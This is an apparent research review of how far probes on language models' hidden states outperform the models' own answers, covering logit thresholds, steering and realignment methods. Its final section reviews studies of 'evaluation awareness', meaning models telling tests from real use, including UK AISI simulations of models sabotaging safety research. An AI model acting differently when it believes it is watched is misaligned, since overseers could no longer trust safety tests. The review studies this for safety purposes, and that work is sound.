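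Prompts also tend to move the criterion more than the ranking in larger models. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested methods for making models less susceptible to misinformation. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of these methods shifted *c* by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed AUC by less than 0.005. But one method lowered the AUC of Gemma 2 27B by 0.072, and another raised it by the same amount. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also reports a larger effect on the criterion than on the ranking, in a study of 13 models and eight families of system prompt.

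The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one option order, the 4B model's margin AUC was 0.03, so it ranked the altered conclusion above the valid one in 97% of pairs. Moving the cutoff left accuracy at about 50%. Exchanging the two labels would raise the AUC to 0.97, so the information had reached the logits with the wrong sign. This result fits none of the three patterns, and an experimenter needs some labelled items to detect it.

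### The maze task

Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which no candidate answer sounds less plausible than another. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows moves such as three units left and two units up, and the candidate states where it ends. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps. A probe that saw only the candidates scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time, with these AUCs:

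| Path length | Margin | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 steps | 0.587 | 0.704 | 0.118 |
| 4–6 steps | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.043 |

Neither reading recovers much information on the longer paths. This is reassuring, because a method that always produced a large gap would be useless, and a model this small probably can't track five moves without writing out the intermediate steps.

The shorter paths fit the shifted-threshold account poorly. The margin's AUC is only 0.087 above chance, while the probe's is 0.205 above chance, and the best cutoff would raise accuracy to only about 56%. So on the task with the best control for plausibility, less than half of what the probe reads reaches the logits. Qwen3-1.7B is closer to the logic result. Its margin AUC was 0.799, and a new cutoff raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

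### The warning about written answers

All of these results depend on a one-word answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out their conclusions, they could no longer show that the hidden states added anything. They trained probes to predict whether a written conclusion was correct and compared them with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, while the probes had 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the hidden states with the visible features didn't help. Most failures were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which could be recognised without checking the logic.

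Poor marking can also create a signal that the probe can detect. Keyword matching accepted 15.7% of the conclusions, while strict marking by two stronger language models accepted 5.5%. Keyword matches depend on surface features of the text, so a probe that detects those features can predict the matches, even for patterns of argument absent from its training data. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe applied before the answer began.

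This is a good reason to require a surface baseline in any study of written answers, but it doesn't refute the studies that lack one. Predicting from visible features was unusually easy here because there were so few correct conclusions and so many fragments. It would probably work less well on one-word factual answers such as "Volvo" and "BMW".

### Is most hidden knowledge already in the logits?

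Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their logic results support this: the margin achieves 83% of the probe's advantage over chance at 0.6B and 98% at 4B and 8B. They acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and in English, and that no model has more than 8 billion parameters. Only the smallest of the three Qwen3 models had a large offset on the main logic prompt.

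A shifted threshold can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between probes and a forced choice on ordinary factual questions, because adding a constant to every margin doesn't change the ranking of the answers to a question.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute the gap to a difference in direction within the activations rather than a shifted threshold. They trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe beat the answers of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by 21.3 and 19.6 points on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.2 points on the science and technology questions in MMLU. On the benchmarks with the largest gaps, the two probes' weights were almost perpendicular in the later layers, from which the researchers infer that knowledge and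 prediction are misaligned.

The angle is weak evidence for this. In Qwen3-4B, the direction the model's output uses was about 75° from the line joining the average valid and altered conclusions, yet it separated the two groups exactly as well as the probe's direction. With so many dimensions, two directions can be almost perpendicular and still rank items similarly, because the ranking depends on how far apart the groups are relative to their spread.

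Some of the gap that Park and colleagues found also seems to come from a bad cutoff. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the right answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that answer in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Correcting the score of that one option might close much of the gap.

Ding and Zhang report that recalibration didn't repair the answers to their causal questions. But every right answer in that test was "Yes", so a large enough threshold shift toward "Yes" would have scored 100%. The result therefore isn't evidence for or against the threshold account.

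#### Rankings worse than chance

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, objects more directly that a shifted threshold can lower accuracy but can't make a ranking worse than chance. Laubrock tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, and converted the AUC of each model's margins into *d*′, which is negative when the ranking is inverted.

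One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a *d*′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, equivalent to an AUC of 0.24, while the median *d*′ for probes across the models was 2.66. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. In many of these conditions, the model's ranking of the texts was also near or below chance, which a shifted threshold alone would not explain. Sixteen labelled examples improved the ranking in 8 of 11 conditions on short chat messages, so examples can do more than shift the threshold.

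However, classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. A probe trained on the newspaper articles also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, because the features that mark AI writing differ between the two. Laubrock notes that a model could score below chance by applying cues that suit one kind of text to another, without misreading its own verdict.

The other task used 748 pairs of true and false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes on all six base models ranked these perfectly, but the margins of two base models did not. Their *d*′ was 0.80 for OLMo 2 7B (an AUC of 0.71) and −0.88 for Apertus 1.5 8B (0.27). Both models almost always answered "False". The best cutoff would raise OLMo 2's accuracy to only about 66%, and no cutoff would help Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to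 imitate example answers, raised *d*′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, which is the highest value possible with 748 pairs.

Laubrock concludes that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but didn't use the result. The probes don't establish this, because every statement in the set was negated, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and country matched and reversing the answer. When Laubrock trained a probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones, it ranked them in the wrong order in both models, as one would expect if the models' hidden states mainly recorded whether the city and country matched. In that case, the models never computed the effect of "not", and the probe supplied it. Training a single probe on plain and negated statements together would test this, because reversing every answer would no longer work.

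## Finding out whether the information is lost or left unused

If a probe still beats a model's answers after the experimenter has corrected the cutoff, three separate questions remain: whether the logits lack the information, whether the model fails to use it, and whether someone could repair the answers by routing it to the logits. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a model's logits may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect, and an experimenter can push a model to the right answer even if the model never worked it out.

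### Comparing the final state with the logits

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, put the first claim in terms of conditional entropy. H(*Z* | *X*) is the uncertainty about *Z*, in bits, that an ideal observer would still have after seeing *X*. Let *Z* be the right answer, *R* the final hidden state at the last token, *S* the logits of the permitted answers, and *Ẑ* the answer with the highest logit. The model computes *S* from *R* and takes *Ẑ* from *S*. Neither step can add information about *Z*, so

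H(*Z* | *R*) ≤ H(*Z* | *S*) ≤ H(*Z* | *Ẑ*)

The difference between the first two terms is the information missing from the logits. A probe–answer gap compares the two ends of the chain, so it also includes information that is present in the logits but lost when the model outputs only the option with the highest one.

In their counterexample, *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, *R* equals *Z*, and the logits for the answers 0 and 1 are (0, *Z* − 2):

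| Right answer | Final state | Logits for 0 and 1 | Model's answer | Probe on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and −2 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |

The model always answers 0, so it is right 50% of the time, while the probe is right 100% of the time. But the second logit also identifies the correct answer, since it is −2 when that answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. H(*Z* | *R*) and H(*Z* | *S*) are therefore both 0 bits, while H(*Z* | *Ẑ*) is 1 bit, so the logits have lost no information about the answer. With two possible answers, moving the cutoff on the margin to −1.5 would correct all the model's errors. With 25, the information could lie in the pattern of all the logits, and no single cutoff would recover it.

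To show that the logits have lost information, an experimenter therefore has to train one decoder on the final state and another on the logits, and compare them on the same items. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. The task comes from an earlier study, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). Each prompt pairs several nouns with action words and adds a block of filler, and the model then has to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs change on every trial, so the model can't answer from memory.

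This version had six pairs and 25 possible action words, with different prompt wordings for training and testing. The measure was log loss, which is low when a decoder gives the right answer a high probability. After 1,000 steps of the model's training, the logit decoder's loss on the model's errors was 1.81 lower than the state decoder's. At the last checkpoint, step 143,000, it was only 0.007 lower on 193 errors, with a 95% interval from 0.18 lower to 0.16 higher. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore found no detectable advantage for the state decoder.

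That is weak evidence that the logits keep everything, because neither decoder could do the task. On the late errors, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, where guessing among the six words in the prompt would give 16.7%. Since the state decoder couldn't find the answer, the comparison can't show whether the logits lost it. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per word, which handicaps the state decoder, with 2,048 inputs, more than the logit decoder, with 25. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge the small sample and the change of wording, and conclude only that the gap doesn't establish a bottleneck at the output.

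The right word ranked second in 22% of the late errors. It would have done so in about 20% if the model had narrowed the answer to the six words in the prompt and then ranked them at random, so the ranking is little evidence that the model had the answer and narrowly missed it. The results are clearer on another of their tasks, in which six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When a model got the value wrong, a probe often recovered the right one, but the probe never did better than the model's own logits. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that the correct answer often has a high probability when a model gives a different one.

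The inequality starts from the final state, but many probes read a middle layer. At the end of training, the probe on Pythia-1.4B's best layer was 31.7 points more accurate than the probe on its final layer. Information may be lost between the two layers, or it may take a form that a linear probe can't read. Comparing decoders at the last layer can't distinguish these two cases.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

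In the earlier study, the probe found the right word on many of the models' errors. With eight pairs in the prompt, it was right 19.6 points more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing among the words listed, averaged over 14 models. Ravulapalli and colleagues also kept the pairs the same and asked about each noun in turn. Averaged over 16 models, the probe gave the word paired with the noun about half the time, compared with 12.5% for a probe that always picked the most recent word.

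They then tried to use the probe's reading to change the answer. They calculated the average hidden state for each action word, took the direction from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer, and added it to the last token's state:

*h*′ = *h* + 0.5 × ‖*h*‖ × *v*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the state and *v* is the direction scaled to length 1. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The method uses no labels on the test items, although training the probe required labels. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. The gains ranged from 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-14B, which was already 89% accurate, to 43.0 for Pythia-1.4B. Steering corrected 10% to 67% of errors, depending on the model, while a random direction of the same length corrected 2% to 18%.

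Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the experiment at several points in training and added steering towards the right answer as a ceiling. The last three columns count the errors that each method repaired:

| Model | Training step | Errors | Towards right answer | Towards probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
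| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

When the probe is right, steering towards its answer is the same as steering towards the right answer, so those two columns differ only because of the probe's mistakes. In Pythia-1.4B, the layer could already control the answer by step 8,000, so better probe readings are the most likely reason for the later rise from 56 repairs to 174. On a separate set of trials, the probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at step 8,000 and on 83% at the end. In Pythia-6.9B, steering towards the right answer also kept improving, so better probe readings can't be the whole explanation there. Ravulapalli and Chadha draw neither conclusion, because their saved totals don't record which targets were wrong on which trials.

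Steering towards the probe's answer can also spoil answers that were already right, which a count of repairs leaves out. At step 8,000, steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, or from 102 right answers in 400 to 95. If it repaired about 56 errors, as in the table, it must have spoiled about 60 of the 102. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% and spoiled only about 7% of the right answers. The eight models in the earlier study lost between 3% and 36% of their right answers.

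### Does the model itself use the information?

Successful steering shows that a layer can influence the answer but, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out, not that the unmodified model uses the same direction. An experimenter who steers towards the right answer supplies the information, and at step 8,000 steering worked on hundreds of trials in which the probe mostly couldn't recover that information.

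Removing the information is a more direct test of use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that deleting a truth probe's direction from a model's hidden states at layer 20 changed the model's response to 18.1% of statements. The researchers also split the states into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each state from a few components at a time. Deleting 16 components that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output changed 12.1% of responses, while deleting random components as a control changed 0.7%. That model seems to use something the probe reads. In other cases removal has very little effect, as Maiya and colleagues found with comparisons of chatbot answers.

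A failed edit is hard to interpret without a positive control. In a study of puzzles with several named candidates, Han and colleagues also tried to steer the final answer along the probe's direction. They first tested the method at the position where the model gives its answer, which should be the easiest place to change it. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information. Ding and Zhang similarly accept that their readable causal direction can't be used to switch the answer.

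*Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a property "causal" if an edit along the probe's direction changes the answer score more than matched control edits do. It concludes that representations become decodable before they become causal. Even a causal direction may not explain a model's errors. In *Legible Failures*, the models' outputs were at least as sensitive to the direction for the right word on errors as on correct trials, so the errors were not caused by later layers ignoring that direction.

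### Separate directions for the right answer and the model's answer

Another way to study whether a model uses the information is to compare two probes that Park and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions. They trained the knowledge probe on the right answers and the prediction probe on the model's own choices. In conference slides from 2026, they report an average angle between the probes of nearly 90° in the later layers, compared with about 88.7° for random directions, and up to 80° in the middle layers. The angle in the later layers is therefore about what chance would produce.

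The two probes' scores are more informative than the angle. Their scores for the same option had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 on the benchmarks with large gaps and 0.97 to 0.99 on those with small gaps. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between misalignment and gap size was 0.976. Park and colleagues call this separation the structural driver of the gap.

The difference between the two probes' scores may be closer to a restatement of the gap. The knowledge probe is trained to predict the right answers and the prediction probe to predict the model's answers, so their scores have to diverge wherever the knowledge probe does better than the model. Where it can't do better, the model's own choice may be its best clue to the right answer. On the science and technology questions in MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B was wrong 35% of the time, yet the knowledge probe picked the same option as the model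 90% of the time.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, applied the same idea to maths problems that have no solution. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions with a missing fact or a contradiction. Models often invent a solution to such problems. The knowledge probe learned whether a problem was solvable, and the "verbalization" probe learned whether the model's written response treated it as solvable, according to a second language model. The cosine similarities they report convert into the angles in the last column:

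| Model | Knowledge AUC | Verbalization AUC | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 75° |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 70° |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 62° |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 60° |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 50° |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 52° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 68° |

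The two directions are distinct, as Xiros and colleagues conclude, but angles of 50° to 75° also mean that the probes have a good deal in common, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be close to 90° apart. Some of the remaining difference may be noise. Even two knowledge probes trained on different halves of the problems would not point in exactly the same direction, and the angle between them would have been a useful baseline. The higher scores for verbalization are unsurprising, since the probes read tokens from the response, where the model may already have stated its verdict.

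The best argument Xiros and colleagues give for tracing invented solutions to verbalization comes from changing the prompt. When the prompt added that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's verdict changed on 55.2% of Gemma's samples, and only the knowledge probe's changed on 8.4%. They infer that the hint affects the model's verbal output more than its knowledge. The training labels make this result likely even if that inference is wrong. The knowledge probe's labels depend on whether the problem is solvable, which the prompt doesn't change, and the probe was trained on responses to all the prompts together, so its training favored ignoring the hint. The verbalization probe's labels change with the response.

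### Writing the probe's choice into the model

The most successful attempt to close a gap on ordinary benchmarks is a method called KAPPA, with which Park and colleagues overwrite the model's choice with the knowledge probe's. For a question with two options, let *p* be the weights of the prediction probe and *q* those of the knowledge probe, with a positive score meaning option A. Leaving out the constants, the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction score equal the knowledge score is

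*h*′ = *h* + *p* × (*q* · *h* − *p* · *h*) ÷ (*p* · *p*)

If *h* = (2, −1), *p* = (1, 0) and *q* = (0, 3), the prediction score is 2 and the knowledge score is −3, so the model is about to choose A although the knowledge score indicates B. The formula changes *h* to (−3, −1), which lowers the prediction score to −3, so the model should now choose B. With more options, the method adjusts all their scores at once. In the experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge score by 30 when they edited one layer and by 10 when they edited several, so the new prediction score in this example would be −90 or −30.

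These are the best accuracies from editing one, three or six layers:

| Benchmark and model | Original answers (%) | After realignment (%) | Knowledge probe (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 86% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 | 25% |
| BBQ (age), Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 58% |
| BBQ (age), Qwen2.5 7B | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 | 25% |
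| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 100% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 72% |

Choosing the number of layers by the test score slightly inflates the method's results, but the gains for Llama on TruthfulQA and BBQ are far too large for that to explain. They show that the method can transfer a probe's choice to the model's answer, but not that the model had the same information in a form it could use, because the method also transfers whatever the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples. On BBQ, that could include how often the right answer is "undetermined". Directions fitted on one benchmark mostly didn't help on others, as they should have if the method corrected a general failure to express knowledge. The exceptions were benchmarks that need similar skills. For example, directions from TruthfulQA raised the agreement between Llama's answers and the knowledge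 probe on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B scored 47.8% when it had to choose an option immediately and 91.6% when it wrote its own solution without seeing any options. Realignment raised the immediate-choice score by less than two points and lowered the written-solution score to 90.7%.

### An attempt that mostly failed: clinical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had much less success. They gave Qwen2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, and asked for free-text assessments. According to their keyword search, its answers identified 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on the model's hidden states had an AUC of 0.982. They report the difference as a gap of 53 points, but AUC and the percentage of hazards identified are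 different measures. The probe's accuracy was 96.3% and the model's was 70.3%, a gap of 26 points.

They then tried several ways of correcting the missed hazards. The last two rows come from a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
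| Raising 20 sparse-autoencoder components linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Steerling-8B: setting hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
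| Steerling-8B: setting random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that models encode near-perfect knowledge of the task and that current methods can't reliably turn it into correct answers. Their results support the second claim for the methods they tested, but several features of the experiment limit what we can infer about the model from that failure.

Many of the apparent errors were marking errors. The keyword search accepted "call your doctor" but missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search found 105 recognised hazards instead of 65 before any steering, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards weren't missed. Basu and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because they used the same search to mark the answers before and after steering. But they had built the correction direction by subtracting the average state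 for missed hazards from the average for recognised ones, so it may partly capture the difference between two ways of phrasing the same advice.

Much of the probe's score also comes from the wording of the cases. The AUC was already 0.964 at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has done very little processing. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages, so a classifier that only told physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUC of about 0.83. A text-only baseline would have shown how much the model contributed.

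The edits may also have been too weak. The correction direction at layer 23 had length 1. Its net benefit rose from 0 cases at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10, the highest strength tested, and was still growing. Ravulapalli and colleagues added a vector half as long as the hidden state itself. The sparse-autoencoder edits changed no verdicts, even with random components. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but there was no positive control, so the edits may have been ineffective.

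All the counts in the table come from cases with a real hazard, so they can't show whether steering also caused false alarms. Xiros and colleagues found that strongly steering Qwen3-4B towards calling problems unsolvable made it give up on 60% to 80% of solvable ones, compared with 1% normally. They prevented most of these false alarms by steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe's estimated chance of an unsolvable problem was above 50%.

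### A model that rarely declines unanswerable questions

Llama 3.1 8B shows an even larger gap on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions of which about 1,030 have no definite answer. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its balanced accuracy was 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

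This doesn't show that the model knows when to decline and fails to do so. The model had to reply to each question rather than say whether it was answerable, and it may have declined trivia questions because it didn't know the answers. The unanswerable questions include subjective and hypothetical ones, which a helpful assistant might reasonably discuss. The answerable questions come from existing question-answering benchmarks, so the probe could do well by recognising the style of question. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were further towards the unanswerable side in its hidden states than the ones it declined. This fits a probe that separates trivia from open discussion better than one that detects a reason to decline.

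The experiment didn't include steering, so it doesn't show whether the information could affect the reply. The natural next step would be to give the model a forced choice by asking, "Does this have a definite answer? Yes or No".

### Why some repairs work and others fail

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Realignment raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 17 points. When Xiros and colleagues steered the same model on unsolvable problems, its hidden states moved in the intended direction, but it declined no more often than before. The same happened with Gemma 4 31B, but the two Qwen3 models did respond to the steering.

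Whether the edit is tailored to each question seems to matter more. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered towards a particular word on each trial, and KAPPA writes a score for each option of each question into the activations. A fixed direction is the same for every question. On TruthfulQA, adding the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers raised Llama's accuracy by 5.6 points, a third of the gain from KAPPA.

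Fixed steering is even less promising when the probe detects only that something has gone wrong. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common label. None of 29 versions of steering reliably improved the model's answers. In the three versions Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of answers, and the same code successfully steered the model towards refusing requests, so the edits weren't too weak.

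Liu attributes this to an overlap between the error direction and the calculations the model needs for the task. Deleting that direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference on average. Another, simpler problem is that knowing an answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal which other option is right. A small neural network trained to edit each state individually did better, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points without any edit, so the model could often reach the right answer in another way.

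The length of the answer may matter too. Most of the successful repairs changed a choice the model was about to make in its next token. In the experiments of Basu and colleagues and of Liu, the effect had to last through a paragraph or more, while the model kept attending to a prompt the edit hadn't changed. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Xiros and colleagues changed long responses in the Qwen3 models. Editing one layer with KAPPA also raised Qwen2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score about as much when the model wrote its own answers (from 41.7% to 44.2%) as when it chose from a list (from 58.8% to 60.6%).

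Sometimes the information can reach the answer, but not through the layer that the experimenter edits. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering towards the right word corrected only 18% of errors on the noun-and-word task, and steering towards the probe's word raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Ravulapalli and colleagues also wrote the probe's word into the prompt just before the question, which raised the same model's accuracy from 27.9% to 68.7% on an easier version of the task. Writing in a wrong word lowered it to 24.9%, so the gain depended on which word was added. An experimenter who had tried only steering would have concluded that this model could hardly use the information.

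## Asking models whether they are being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its simulations. But it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

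There are three common ways to measure whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. An experimenter can ask the model directly, train a probe to read the distinction from its hidden states, or search its reasoning and replies for unprompted remarks about testing. These measurements often disagree, and any of them can be wrong.

### A question at the end of a transcript

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) loaded a finished transcript into a model's context and added a user message asking whether the interaction was an evaluation. The model gave a short explanation before its answer. In a paired version, they showed the model two transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

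A model can recognise a test from the task or from unrealistic surroundings. To separate these two cues, Souly and colleagues summarised tasks from real coding sessions by the institute's staff, then ran the same tasks in a simulation where another model played the user and made up the software tools' output. In the paired version, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulated task instead gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, accuracy was high, and the models' explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive.

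Souly and colleagues take the near-chance result as evidence that their simulation is realistic. That is plausible, but a model that had detected the simulation and answered wrongly would have produced the same result, and there is no way to tell which happened without a probe.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 of them from evaluations, and scored each transcript by the share of questions that the model answered with "evaluation". On the same software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 gave that answer at least 89% of the time when asked where the interaction came from, but almost never when asked about the motivation behind it. Both answers are defensible because a benchmark can consist of realistic work.

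Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. This gives the answers some of the benefit of labelled data, which usually only the probe has. AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

They also found that 11.25% of the variance in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model wrote them. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. This could affect the institute's comparison, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions and the model under test wrote the simulated ones.

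### Changing only the format

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared the answers of open-weight models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the output of probes on their activations. They first had 37 models classify 500 chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment (real use), and 24 of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

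Test questions tend to have a distinctive format, so a model can do well by recognising it. Nayan and colleagues therefore used another set of 5,733 prompts, in which evaluation and deployment prompts each appeared in both benchmark-style and casual formats. The AUC of Gemma 2 9B's answers was 0.676 on the chat transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models called nearly every benchmark-style prompt an evaluation, whatever its purpose.

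A probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.718 on the same 5,733 prompts, while the model's answers were at chance. But that was the highest score among 41 layers, which averaged 0.537, so choosing the best layer probably accounts for some of the probe's lead over the answers. Gemma 3 1B had the best answers of any model on this set, scoring 0.622, and its probe scored 0.745.

In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues kept the items the same and changed the text around them. The 400 items came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a test of what models can tell about their own circumstances. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

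| Version of the prompt | Accuracy of answers (%) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 0.996 |
| Asks for reasoning and answer in a fixed format | 51.0 | 0.983 |
| States that the AI is undergoing testing | 42.7 | 0.991 |
| Also warns that training could modify the AI | 33.8 | 0.991 |

They conclude that the changes destroy the model's answer but not its internal representation. However, the last two versions tell the model it is being tested, which makes the comparison less clear. "Test" is then a reasonable answer to every item, but the scoring counts it as wrong on the half labelled "deployment". With the shorter notice, accuracy rose by 27.5 points on the test items and fell by 57 points on the deployment items. Even the fixed-format version tells the model that its reasoning will be evaluated.

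The probe is also measured by AUC and the answers by accuracy. An equal shift in every score can lower accuracy but not AUC, so the probe could look more robust even if the notice had affected both readings equally. A shift towards "test" can't explain the whole drop, though, since always answering "test" would still score 50%.

The probe's near-perfect scores also need checking, because it was trained on labelled items from the same dataset and may have picked up differences in wording that a text-only baseline could also find. A simpler probe, based on the difference between average hidden states, scored near chance. Nayan and colleagues say this rules out leakage between the training and test items, but a simpler probe is also worse at memorising, so its failure is weak evidence that the other probe didn't memorise. When they built probes from separate pairs of contrasting prompts, the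 best layer of Gemma 2 9B reached only 0.707 on a subset of this task. Across all models, the best layers ranged from 0.595 to 0.860.

They also report that nearly every model's probe did better than its answers. But the probe scores in that comparison come from the Situational Awareness Dataset and the answer scores from the chat transcripts, so the difference isn't a probe–answer gap as defined earlier.

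### Unprompted remarks

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probes with unprompted remarks in six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described real use or an evaluation. They tested whether the probes could tell real conversations from prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUC above 0.7.

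Each model also replied three times to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 graded the replies from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade was below 0.19 at every layer. In four of the six models, random directions produced a higher maximum correlation than the probe did.

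The models clearly don't remark on everything a probe can detect, but the low correlations exaggerate the disagreement. If a share *p* of replies scores above 0, even a probe that ranks all of those replies first can reach a correlation of only about

√(3 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

That is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of replies scored above 0, and 0.07 for Nemotron 49B, where 0.17% did. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so the correlation measures how well the probe predicts which test prompts a model will remark on, not how well it separates tests from real use.

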